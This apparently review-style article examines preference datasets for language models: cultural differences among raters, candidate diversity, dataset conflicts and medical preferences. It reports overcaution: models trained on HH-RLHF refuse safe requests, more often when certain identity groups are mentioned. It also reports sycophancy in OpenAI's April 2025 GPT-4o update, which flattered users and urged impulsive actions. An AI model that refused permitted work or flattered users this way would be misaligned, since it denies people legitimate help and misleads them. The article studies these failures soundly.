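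This is good evidence that relevance can outweigh cultural origin. Developers should expect the same of ordinary requests, since people in any country will prefer an answer that addresses the question to one that misses it. The study is weaker evidence that tastes are alike across cultures, because readers had to say which moral better captured a lesson of the story, and people with different values can agree about what a story teaches. The researchers also passed every moral through another language to remove the advantage of native phrasing, which real users would notice. Wu and Piper warn that their sample was too small to detect subtle cultural effects.

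### What else differs between the groups

Groups of raters from different countries usually differ in other ways too, and those differences can exaggerate or hide a cultural gap.

Language can make countries look more different or more similar than they are. In the five-country survey, each country had its own translation, so the effects of a poor Hindi translation would look like an Indian preference. PRISM and D3CODE avoided this by using English throughout, but they could then recruit only people who read English well. These people may have more in common with British and American raters than their neighbours do, which would make countries look too similar.

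Recruitment also differs between countries. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several Asian countries, relied mainly on two commercial suppliers of raters, while partners in Taiwan, Pakistan and Bangladesh found volunteers. The Indian ratings came from 12 people, four for each of three language groups. If the Pakistani and Indian verdicts differ, the reason could be nationality, the difference between volunteers and paid workers, or the personalities of the 12 Indian raters.

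Pay affects who takes part and how carefully they work. PRISM paid everyone £9 an hour, a modest wage in London but a good one in many other places. D3CODE adjusted its rates to each country. Pay can also distort the record of where people are from. Saakyan and colleagues note that workers with several nationalities may report the one that earns them the most, and they consider country of birth or longest residence a better guide.

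People may also use the same instructions and response options differently. Davani and colleagues gave half their raters a definition of extremely offensive language and let the others use their own. All of them could answer "I do not understand this message". Raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia. Americans are unlikely to understand English comments less well than Chinese raters, so they may have been readier to admit confusion. If so, some of the other regions' ratings were guesses.

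Giving everyone the same prompts and answers, as the five-country survey did, removes the effect of topic. To account for differences between recruitment platforms and each person's own inconsistency, a study would also need to recruit through two platforms in each country and ask people some questions twice. It could then compare the difference between countries with the variation from these two sources. The DICES researchers did something close to this with two countries and found that both sources of variation were large.

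### What a country or demographic label can predict

The default answers in the five-country survey can be used to estimate how much knowing someone's country helps predict their choice. Americans and Indians differed most, with 61% of Americans and 35% of Indians choosing the default. In a group with equal numbers of each, always guessing that a person did not choose the default would be right 52% of the time. Guessing that Americans chose it and Indians did not would be right 63% of the time, which is 11 points better but still wrong for more than a third of people. Knowing the country would not improve predictions for French and Italian participants, who chose the default 51% and 53% of the time, because the best guess is the same for both.

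Labels are more useful for describing a population. They can help a developer estimate what share of users in a country will dislike an answer, or decide where to recruit raters. Someone still has to collect the judgements. Saakyan and colleagues had four fairly small language models predict whether most raters in each quadrant would find an item unsafe. They trained two on human ratings and prompted the other two to imitate raters from each quadrant. On D3CODE, which covers all four quadrants, none of the models was consistently better than answering "unsafe" every time.

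A demographic pattern from one country may not hold in another, so a developer who learns that older Americans dislike a certain tone can't assume that older Brazilians do. In D3CODE, the effects of age and gender on ratings varied between cultural zones. The other seven datasets showed no clear sign of this, but only D3CODE was balanced by gender and age within each zone, so the variation may have been undetectable in the others.

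Grouping people by their values instead of their location does not reliably solve the problem. Davani and colleagues sorted raters into six groups by their answers to a questionnaire about moral beliefs. One group was more united in its ratings than any region, but another agreed less among themselves than with outsiders. Earlier research that Saakyan and colleagues cite found that a rater's own past behaviour predicts their safety judgements better than demographics do. That information costs more to collect, and anonymous datasets such as HH-RLHF cannot provide it.

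## What can a dataset not teach because raters were never shown it?

A dataset can miss what its target users want even when the raters resemble them. A comparison reveals a preference only where the candidate responses differ, and language models usually write the candidates. Zhang and colleagues at Meta give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular reply about giving themselves time to heal. If every candidate is secular, a religious rater still has to pick one, perhaps the warmest or the shortest. The label then looks like anyone else's, and the dataset doesn't record the wish for religious comfort.

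The Bradley–Terry model shows why more labels would not help. Suppose religious raters value a response at q(x, y) + w × s(y). Here s(y) is 1 if the response offers religious comfort and 0 if it doesn't, w is how much the raters care about that, and q covers everything else. The model uses only the gap between two responses:

gap = q(x, A) − q(x, B) + w × (s(A) − s(B))

If both responses are secular, the last term is zero, so the training loss doesn't depend on w and adding more such comparisons doesn't help estimate it. The reward model will still score any religious answer, but the score will come from the base model's tendencies and from patterns in other features, such as length, because no rater ever judged religious comfort.

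Testing on held-out comparisons won't reveal that a kind of answer is missing if the candidates are as similar to one another as those in the training data. Suppose religious and secular raters see only secular answers and agree about which is best. A reward model trained on either group would predict both groups' choices equally well, so the transfer gap would be zero, even though the religious raters never saw the kind of answer they wanted.

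### How similar are the answers of different models?

Zhang and colleagues asked 21 language models, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, for open-ended answers to the prompts from their five-country survey. Each model answered every prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1, a setting that allows considerable randomness in word choice. GPT-4o then compared each model's answer with the survey's balanced answer and placed the model's answer on the value scales used for the human participants.

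In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the quadrant that combines secular-rational and self-expression values, while the participants' scores were spread over all four quadrants. To measure the overlap, the researchers took the lowest model score on each scale and found that 41% of participants scored at least that high on both.

The other 59% may still like what models write, because that figure leaves out every case in which a participant chose Llama's default answer, as Americans did more than half the time. Chance also spreads people's scores more widely than the models' scores, because each person's score is based on far fewer prompts. But the count makes the models look better in one respect, because it includes people whose views are more secular than any model's answers.

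A more direct measure is how often a set of four answers, the most that raters usually see, includes a particular value. On average across the models, only 15% of sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. (The researchers also say that one or the other was missing in 60 to 80% of cases, which is slightly lower than the 85% that their average for traditional answers implies.)

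More samples would be an inefficient remedy. If a model writes a traditional answer with probability p each time, the chance of at least one in n independent samples is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Coverage of 15% with four samples implies that p is about 4%. Reaching 60% would then take 23 samples per prompt. It would take more if the traditional answers were concentrated in a few prompts, as they probably are.

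Changing the temperature did not reliably help either, because different words can express the same values. GPT-4o began all four of its answers to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" with "Of course!"

The language of the prompt made more difference. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models' answers leaned the same way as in English, but less strongly, and in Hindi some models' answers moved towards traditional and survival values. A small Llama model's introduction to a paper on Wikipedia stressed civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access and saving time in Hindi. Zhang and colleagues suggest that translating answers from other languages could add variety to an English dataset, but they did not test this.

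The models in this study are older than those now in use, and two scales cannot measure every way answers can be similar. But *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used another method, with 26,000 prompts from real users that had no single correct answer, and also found that different models gave similar answers.

### Why models give the majority's answer

Preference training may itself cause some of this similarity. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when groups disagree, a model trained with the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty gives the majority's answer at a rate far above the majority's share of the population.

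The formula for the best achievable model multiplies the odds of two answers by e^(gap/β), so the effect can be large. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a secular answer to a religious one, odds of 1.5 to 1, and the model was initially equally likely to write either. With β at 0.1, the model's odds become 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so it writes the religious answer less than 2% of the time, although 40% of raters prefer it. If a developer uses this model to write candidates for a new dataset, only about 7% of sets of four will include a religious answer. One dataset's majority can therefore limit what the next dataset can measure, even with entirely different raters.

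The remedy in the same paper, Soft Preference Learning, splits the penalty into two parts with separate weights:

average score + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

Entropy measures how varied the model's answers are, and cross-entropy measures how unlikely those answers are under the original model. The usual penalty is the special case where α equals β. In the example, raising α to 1 would restore the 60–40 split.

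### New labels on PRISM's original answers

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the candidates matter by keeping PRISM's prompts and changing the answers. They chose PRISM because its raters are relatively diverse and its conversations often concern values, so neither could easily explain a failure. They trained on 5,463 opening prompts and tested on 608 others, with three sets of candidates:

- four independent samples from one Llama model
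- PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models (not the 21 described above)
- four answers that the same Llama model wrote together, after an instruction to make them represent diverse values

The researchers call the last method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Although the instruction named no particular values, it raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60% on the prompts from the survey, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%. The models could evidently write such answers but rarely did so by default.

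GPT-4o replaced the human raters and always chose the answer closest to one target value. The researchers then tried to teach that value to two Llama chat models in four ways:

- putting ten examples of preferred answers in the prompt
- training on the preferred answers alone
- DPO
- a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which a model writes several answers and learns from how they score relative to one another

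The table shows how often the smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, expressed the target value more strongly after DPO than its original version did. A rate of 50% would mean no change.

| Target value | One model, independent samples | 21 models, PRISM's answers | One model, diverse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
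| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Standard methods learn these values poorly from PRISM's answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these methods cannot learn them, but the 21 models' answers gave small gains for traditional values and somewhat larger ones for survival values. Asking one model for diverse answers worked much better than taking ordinary answers from the 21 models.

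The top row supports the explanation based on contrast. The models already wrote secular-rational answers by default, so PRISM had plenty of them, but it lacked alternatives to compare them with. Adding those alternatives made even the secular-rational value easier to learn.

The diverse answers gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was teaching the smaller model survival values through examples in its prompt, after which it expressed those values more strongly only 43% of the time. Ten examples in the prompt also had little effect on traditional values, so a developer who relies on prompting may gain much less than one who retrains the model.

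The reinforcement learning results need more caution. Models trained on PRISM's answers sometimes collapsed into refusals or replied "no" to almost everything, so the researchers used a stronger penalty to keep many of them closer to their starting point, which alone would reduce how much they learned. For traditional values, however, the penalty was the same for the independent samples and the diverse answers, and the smaller model's win rate was 51.2% with the independent samples and 82.7% with the diverse answers.

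### How far does the evidence go?

GPT-4o both labelled the training pairs and judged the results. On 120 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, it scored 85.8% for the traditional scale and 78.3% for the survival scale. These errors matter less here because the experiment tests whether a model can learn the judge's preference, whatever it is. The same judge labelled all three sets, which differed only in their candidates. But a model trained this way could learn a caricature of traditional values that people with those values would not recognise.

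Human raters would probably also produce a smaller effect. The judge looked only at the target value, whereas people also care about accuracy, tone and usefulness. A religious rater may well choose a helpful secular answer over a clumsy religious one.

Zhang and colleagues describe their positive result as weaker than their negative one. If a dataset can't teach two of the best-known differences in human values, it probably misses others too. Success on those two doesn't show that the method covers preferences about, say, humour or privacy. The method can only produce the kinds of diversity that the model generates when asked, and even then 40% of the sets had no traditional answer, though some of those prompts may not have called for one.

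Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, compared independent samples with two other ways of getting varied answers: requesting several at once, and requesting them one at a time while showing the model its earlier answers. Both produced more variety at similar quality. However, the study measured variety in wording and in the steps of a solution, and answers that differ in these ways may still express the same values.

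### What PRISM and Community Alignment can measure

The Meta researchers used the diverse-answers method to build Community Alignment. They gave its raters the same instruction that PRISM's raters had received for conversations about values, which makes the two datasets useful to compare. Movva and colleagues distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences (the ways its paired responses differ) from its expressed preferences (the differences that predict raters' choices). They extracted both automatically from the English part of each dataset. The table shows some of the differences they found, with the change in a response's chance of winning after adjusting for length.

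| Dataset | What one response does and the other doesn't | Share of pairs | Effect on winning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of refusing or replying briefly | 23% | +44 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | 20% | −14 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | 10% | +9 |
| Community Alignment | Offers cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | 27% | −25 |
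| Community Alignment | Recommends traditional, cautious choices that respect authority | 20% | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Recommends less well-known options | 13% | −7 |

PRISM's answers differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with the question, while Community Alignment's differ more in what they recommend. On average, Community Alignment's raters favoured traditional, cautious advice, and the strength of that preference varied between countries. The 23 contrasts that Movva and colleagues identified in PRISM include no similar one, although their method looks for at most 32 and could miss a rare one.

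The most likely reason is how the candidate responses were written, but the datasets also have different raters and prompts. Movva and colleagues did not isolate the cause. Doing so would require showing the same raters both kinds of responses to the same prompts.

Varying the candidate responses also has a drawback, because a value often appears alongside something raters dislike for another reason. The irrelevant mentions of sustainability in Community Alignment are one example. Spiritual reflections are another, since they tend to replace practical details. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to score religious comfort lower for the bereaved user, which might be worse than having no evidence about it. Better candidates would be equally helpful and differ only in the value at issue.

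Using a single model leaves other gaps. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 small reward models on each dataset, leaving out a different fifth of the raters each time. They compared how well the reward models predicted a choice with and without its rater in the training data. In PRISM, the most important factor was which language model wrote each answer. The reward models favoured some language models' styles and often mispredicted new pairs in which the favoured language model's answer had lost. They also readily learned that raters prefer compliance to refusal.

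Answers in Community Alignment rarely differ in such ways, because one Llama model wrote them all. The dataset therefore avoids PRISM's shortcut, but it can teach a reward model little about when to refuse or add a warning. Asking several models for diverse answers might combine the advantages of both datasets, but Zhang and colleagues did not try it.

### New raters for old pairs

A developer who distrusts a dataset's original raters might keep the prompts and answers and pay people from the target group to label them again. This works for any preference that the pairs can measure. In 24% of the HH-RLHF pairs that Movva and colleagues analysed, one reply gives direct advice and the other asks a clarifying question. Having Brazilian raters label those pairs could show whether Brazilians share the original workers' preference for direct advice.

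New raters can't reveal a preference if no pair of answers differs on it, however many the developer hires. The PRISM experiment in effect relabelled the data with an unusually consistent rater. New labels on the original answers raised the smaller model's win rate for traditional values to 56.3%, while labels on fresh answers to the same prompts raised it to 81.2%. If the old pairs lack the relevant contrast, the developer should keep the prompts and spend the labelling budget on new answers.

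The developer still has to find out which contrasts matter to the target users, and the range of values a language model generates may not include them. Before their main survey, Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller study with about 200 people in each of the five countries. Participants judged prepared answers to ten prompts, describing what they wanted if none suited them, and then wrote their own ideal answers to four more prompts. The samples were not representative, but a participant who wanted religious comfort could ask for it even if no model had produced it.

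## Do preferences collected for one product suit another?

People want different things from different products. Someone who enjoys a joke under a Reddit post may not want one from a tax adviser, and a programmer who reads explanations in a chat window may not want them when an editor completes a line of code. A preference dataset records choices made in one setting, and a developer can't tell from the labels how much the setting influenced them. Before reusing the data, the developer needs to know which traits the raters rewarded and why.

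### Finding out what raters rewarded

Movva and colleagues developed a method that finds these traits without anyone guessing them first. An OpenAI embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one response's list from the other's represents how the two responses differ, but not in a form people can read.

A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, only about four of which are active for a typical pair. This limit pushes each feature towards a single recognisable difference, such as one response using emojis when the other doesn't. A feature's value is positive if response A shows the trait more and negative if response B does.

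To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs of responses in which the feature is strong and describes the difference between the responses in a single phrase. A smaller version of GPT-5 then reads 300 other pairs and picks the response in each that better fits the phrase. The researchers keep the name only if these picks correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features in each dataset pass this test.

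The last step estimates how each feature relates to the raters' choices:

Pr(A preferred) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

The length term matters because raters often favour longer answers, so without it any trait that tends to make answers longer would appear popular. The researchers convert β into an effect on winning, which is the change in A's chance of winning when A, rather than B, shows the trait more. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request has an effect of −31 percentage points. Because the order of the two responses is random, this means refusals win about 34.5% of the time against answers of equal length, which win the other 65.5%.

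These few features predict choices fairly well. The researchers measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672, and a reward model trained on the same data averaged 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing.

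The method explained 93% of what a reward model learns from Chatbot Arena but only 30% of what it learns from HH-RLHF. One reason may be that the features describe the responses without the prompt. Adding information about how the prompt and response relate improved predictions for HH-RLHF more than for the average dataset. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, so the results only concern matters of judgement.

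A further check used the written explanations that some Community Alignment raters gave for their choices. As classified by a language model, the explanation matched at least one of the pair's four active features in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for four random inactive features.

The effects are correlations, and Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that a trait caused anyone's choice. A trait may appear alongside something else that raters disliked, and a reward model can learn the trait either way. If the trait and the real cause no longer appear together in the new product, a reward model that learned the trait will give the wrong scores.

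### Opposite preferences

Raters in all the datasets tended to prefer direct, relevant answers, and they tended to prefer headings or lists to plain paragraphs. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset. The table shows some of them.

| Dataset | What one response does and the other doesn't | Share of pairs | Effect on winning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | 16% | −31 |
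| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate role-play | 9% | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | 9% | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | 23% | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or an informal tone | 10% | +7 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | 18% | +10 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | 12% | +8 |
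| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | 23% | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps instead of general advice about mindset | 15% | +17 |

The clearest conflict is over refusals, which Arena voters voted against and Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred when a request was violent or illegal. Reddit voters liked jokes and informality, while raters in HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked them. Of the 12 traits compared across datasets, an informal tone had the largest effect in PRISM, and that effect was negative. Reddit voters also favoured responses that criticised and stressed harmful consequences, which Community Alignment's raters marked down.

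The settings in which the preferences were collected may explain these differences. An Arena voter who types a request usually wants it fulfilled, so even a well-worded refusal doesn't help. Anthropic's crowdworkers didn't need their requests answered, because their job was to provoke harmful replies and identify them. Reddit voters are an audience reading a discussion, so they may enjoy a joke that doesn't help the person who asked. PRISM's raters often discussed abortion or religion, where a flippant answer is likely to annoy them.

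These explanations are plausible but untested. Different people rated each dataset, so the conflicts could also reflect who they were.

### What happens when the datasets are mixed?

Contradictory preferences in a mixture may cancel out, as Movva and colleagues point out, or affect the trained model in unexpected ways. The effects in the table give a rough idea of what would happen to refusals. In HH-RLHF, an effect of −14 means that the refusal wins about 57% of the time. If a developer mixed equal amounts of the two datasets, 16 of every 25 pairs involving a refusal would come from Arena and 9 from HH-RLHF. Refusals would win:

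(16 × 34.5% + 9 × 57%) / 25 ≈ 43%

A reward model that learned one rule from all these pairs would still score refusals lower. HH-RLHF would have to be almost four times as large as the Arena data for refusals to score higher. This estimate is approximate because the Arena trait covers every kind of refusal, while the HH-RLHF trait covers violent and illegal requests. But it shows that the result can depend on dataset sizes, which developers may have chosen for other reasons.

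A reward model takes the prompt as input along with the response, so it may learn two rules instead of an average. It could score refusals higher for prompts that resemble the crowdworkers' provocations and compliance higher for prompts that resemble Arena requests. The new product might then refuse one user and comply with another who asked for the same thing in different words, and neither rule would come from a decision about what that product should refuse.

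### Preferences that lose their context

Raters in HH-RLHF disliked replies that expressed uncertainty, which made sense in 2022, when models were weak and often said they didn't know when they could have helped. But a reward model trained on these choices may learn that expressing uncertainty is always bad. Movva and colleagues cite earlier research that found training on HH-RLHF makes models more overconfident. An assistant that never admits doubt is irritating when used for research and could be dangerous when used for medicine.

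In Community Alignment, the −34 points for mentioning sustainability seem to come from answers that raised it where it was irrelevant. One person wanted ideas for an elegant formal outfit and got an answer about renting clothes or buying them second-hand to help the environment. A beginner who wanted to build a website got advice to consider its environmental impact and find a host that used renewable energy. In both cases, the rater preferred an answer that kept to the task.

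Irrelevance may not fully explain the dislike, because its strength varied significantly with the raters' politics and, to a lesser extent, their country. This suggests that some raters also objected to the message. In another example, someone asked what was driving the growth of remote work, and the rejected answer mentioned lower emissions from commuting, which is at least a possible factor. A developer of an advice service on green living couldn't tell from the labels how much of the effect to discard.

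Both datasets would benefit from pairs in which the trait is appropriate, such as a careful "I'm not sure" against a confident mistake, or advice on cutting emissions for someone who asked for it.

### Reversing votes

A developer who knows which trait is causing problems can also change the labels. Movva and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model on the Arena votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where random guessing scores 25%. The model scored 8.9% on the safety questions. It had learned a consistent preference opposite to the benchmark's.

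The researchers then found the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of them. With all 1,000 reversed, the reward model's safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, which was still less than half. Accuracy on the benchmark's other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error. The two Arena releases contained roughly 240,000 votes before filtering, so a small number of votes on one topic had a large effect.

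Reversing the same votes also changed the ranking of chat models on Chatbot Arena's leaderboard, where the Elo ratings of 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. A developer who uses the leaderboard to choose a model for a children's homework service is therefore reusing the votes of people who wanted fewer refusals.

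After checking examples, the researchers judged these votes wrong because the losing answers had correctly refused toxic requests. Many of the requests were for sexual or violent material, but not all are clear-cut. In one, the user wanted a darkly comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who had apparently eaten the other passengers. One model wrote it, and the other refused. The voter preferred the interview, and an editor of horror fiction might too.

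The benchmark cannot settle such cases because its own authors had to decide which requests a model should refuse. Better safety accuracy shows that the reversed votes agree more closely with those decisions. That is probably an improvement for a general assistant open to anyone, but the original votes may be closer to what users of a service for novelists need, at least on fiction. The method shows a developer which votes to review, but the developer still needs a policy for the new product.

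### What did "harmless" mean in HH-RLHF?

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) examines the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, a dataset that might be reused as a source of safer preferences. Anthropic deliberately left harm undefined to encourage variety, and the crowdworkers interpreted it very differently. Some tried to get help with violent crimes, while others asked what the model would write in alphabet soup or whether time only flows forward. The dataset doesn't record how serious each case is, so all cases count equally in training.

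The researchers read 4,200 of the replies that the dataset records as the more harmless in their pairs, and sorted them into three groups:

- **Acceptable (11.8%).** The model refused, or explained why the request was harmful.
- **Unhelpful (44.5%).** The reply did no harm because the model failed, for example by misunderstanding the question or writing nonsense.
- **Harmful (43.7%).** The reply answered the harmful request or expressed a harmful opinion, but the alternative was worse.

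Only one researcher sorted each reply, so others might sort them differently. But the proportions are not surprising given how Anthropic collected the data. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply at each step, and the conversation continued from there. Bai and colleagues noted that these conversations therefore got worse as they went on, while the helpfulness conversations got better, and warned that this difference caused subtle problems in training.

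A comparison between two replies can't show that both are bad. If a crowdworker chooses a mild insult over a severe one, the reward model learns that the mild one is better, but not whether either is acceptable. Such comparisons were adequate for ranking the replies of Anthropic's early models. But the crowdworkers never judged whether the winning replies were examples of good behaviour, so a developer who treats them that way is using the data for a different purpose.

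Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three older base models on the data. They chose models with no extensive safety training so that they could attribute the results to HH-RLHF. They tested the trained models on XSTest, which contains unsafe requests and safe ones that sound dangerous.

| Base model | Unsafe requests refused after training on the helpfulness half | Unsafe requests refused after training on both halves | Safe requests refused after training on both halves |
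|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 61.2% | 33.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4% | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.0% | 62.5% | 26.0% |

Training on the harmlessness half made all three models refuse far more unsafe requests, which was much of what Anthropic intended. It also made them refuse many safe ones. In some of these refusals, the model simply said it didn't understand the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the GPT-2 model's replies, up from 0.1%, often in phrases of this kind. Such replies were common among the preferred replies in the harmlessness half, although raters across the whole dataset tended to reject them.

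The models also refused safe requests at different rates depending on which group the request mentioned. The researchers inserted different identity terms into 50 questions about discrimination. The GPT-2 model refused 92% of the safe questions that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 20% for "older" and 30% for "young". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness half of the dataset, where crowdworkers were provoking the model, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness half. The models seem to have learned to treat mentions of some groups as a sign of danger.

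To test this, the researchers removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of the 50 terms and retrained the models. Refusals of safe requests fell from 33.7% to 23.2% for GPT-2 and from 26.0% to 21.4% for OPT, but rose slightly for Pythia. All three retrained models also refused fewer unsafe requests, so part of the change was that the models became less cautious in general.

The models were small and old, and the researchers detected refusals by searching for set phrases. Their training method may also have made the problem worse, because they trained the models to imitate the preferred replies before using DPO. By their own count, most of the preferred replies in the harmlessness half of the data were unhelpful or harmful. A reward model trained only on the comparisons would not copy the replies directly, but it could still learn to link certain groups with refusal.

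By late 2024, more than 1,000 papers had cited the paper that introduced HH-RLHF, and developers had used the dataset to train over 200 models. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 of the most prominent of these papers and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most used the data to test training methods or cited it as background. Half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often describing it as an unavoidable result of making models safer. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that part of this trade-off comes from the quality of the data. They connect the problem to what other scholars call the "portability trap", in which people apply a solution designed for one setting to another where it does harm.

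### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

Feedback collected inside a product can be a poor fit for the purpose even though the raters are the product's own users, as OpenAI found in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

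The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These are ratings of single replies rather than comparisons, but they raise the same question of what a user's approval means. A thumbs-down usually shows that something went wrong, so the signal is useful for finding faults. It is a much weaker measure of whether advice is good, because people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, and they press the button before they know how the advice turns out. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

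OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Besides adding the new signal, the update changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the new signal's effect, so how much it contributed is uncertain.

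OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users also seemed to like the model. However, the trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well on these measures as well as on the training signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It later called that decision wrong.

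OpenAI found the problem after two days of monitoring. It changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

OpenAI also said that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. An agreeable tone does little harm to someone who wants help with a birthday message, but it can hurt someone deciding whether to stop taking medication. Preference data can therefore stop suiting the product it was collected for when people use that product differently, even if its owner, country and language stay the same.

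### Code completion, editing and chat

Programmers use AI in several ways that call for different kinds of answers. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an extension for a popular code editor that offered two completions from different models and recorded which one the programmer accepted. Over three months, they collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 people on ten models.

They compared the resulting ranking with rankings from Chatbot Arena, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.62 with the ranking for Chatbot Arena's coding questions and 0.48 with its general ranking. With ten models at most, these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that votes from a chat site only partly predict what programmers accept in an editor. This is probably because the tasks differ. Filling a gap in existing code accounts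 for most requests in the editor but only 2.6% of the coding requests on Chatbot Arena. Preferences changed little between programming languages but varied considerably between tasks such as building websites and designing algorithms.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing reward models could predict programmers' choices in three settings, with about 500 comparisons in each: completions in an editor, edits made on instruction, and chat. PairRM, a small reward model, was right 47% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. GRM-Gemma-2B reached 60.8% on completions, but only 45.8% on edits and 53.4% on chat. In a sample of 30 examples per setting, human annotators' majority view matched the programmer's choice 67% to 83% of the time, so the choices were not random.

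Both reward models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and larger ones may do better. But GRM-Gemma-2B had led its size class on RewardBench, and that did not guarantee success with these programmers. Large language models acting as judges also struggled, and the best results in each setting were 6 to 18 points above guessing.

The researchers used a method similar to that of Movva and colleagues to find out where the judges went wrong. For completions, the judges gave too much weight to whether the code worked and too little to whether it was clear. Clarity matters there because other people will later read a line inserted into a shared file. In chat, the judges preferred longer explanations of code than the programmers did. Mittal and colleagues conclude that what counts as good code depends on how the programmer is working.

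### Doctors' preferences and patient safety

In medicine, the answer a doctor prefers is not necessarily the safest. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians in at least 28 countries. The clinicians chose between answers from 13 language models without knowing which model wrote each answer. They also scored the answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, so the researchers could compare each choice with the same person's view of safety. Complete data were available for 5,168 comparisons.

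| Score of the preferred answer, compared with the other | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety because, in between 39% and 46% of votes, the preferred answer was rated no safer than the other. But in nearly all of these votes the two answers tied on safety, so the clinician had to choose on other grounds. When the harmlessness scores differed, the clinician preferred the safer answer 93% of the time, and when the accuracy scores differed, the clinician preferred the more accurate answer 97% of the time. This agreement may be somewhat inflated, since a clinician who liked an answer might also have scored it generously.

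The ties still matter for training because a reward model learns only from which answer won, so it can't separate votes about safety from votes about presentation. The researchers found that length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did. They call these surface features, but completeness is partly a medical quality, since an answer that omits a warning sign is both incomplete and unsafe. *MedArena* (2026), which collected preferences from 305 clinicians, found that its ranking of models stayed largely the same after adjusting for style, and that length alone did not explain the ranking. Clinicians evidently respond to more than style, but a ranking that holds after this adjustment could still favour unsafe models.

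A vote also shows only which answer was better, and both may be dangerous. Clinicians judged 87% of answers to questions about electrocardiograms, which required the models to read an image, inaccurate, but each comparison still had a winner. In endocrinology, less than 1% of answers were inaccurate. A reward model trained on votes from both specialties would receive the same kind of label for a winning electrocardiogram answer, which is usually wrong, as for a winning endocrinology answer, which is usually sound.

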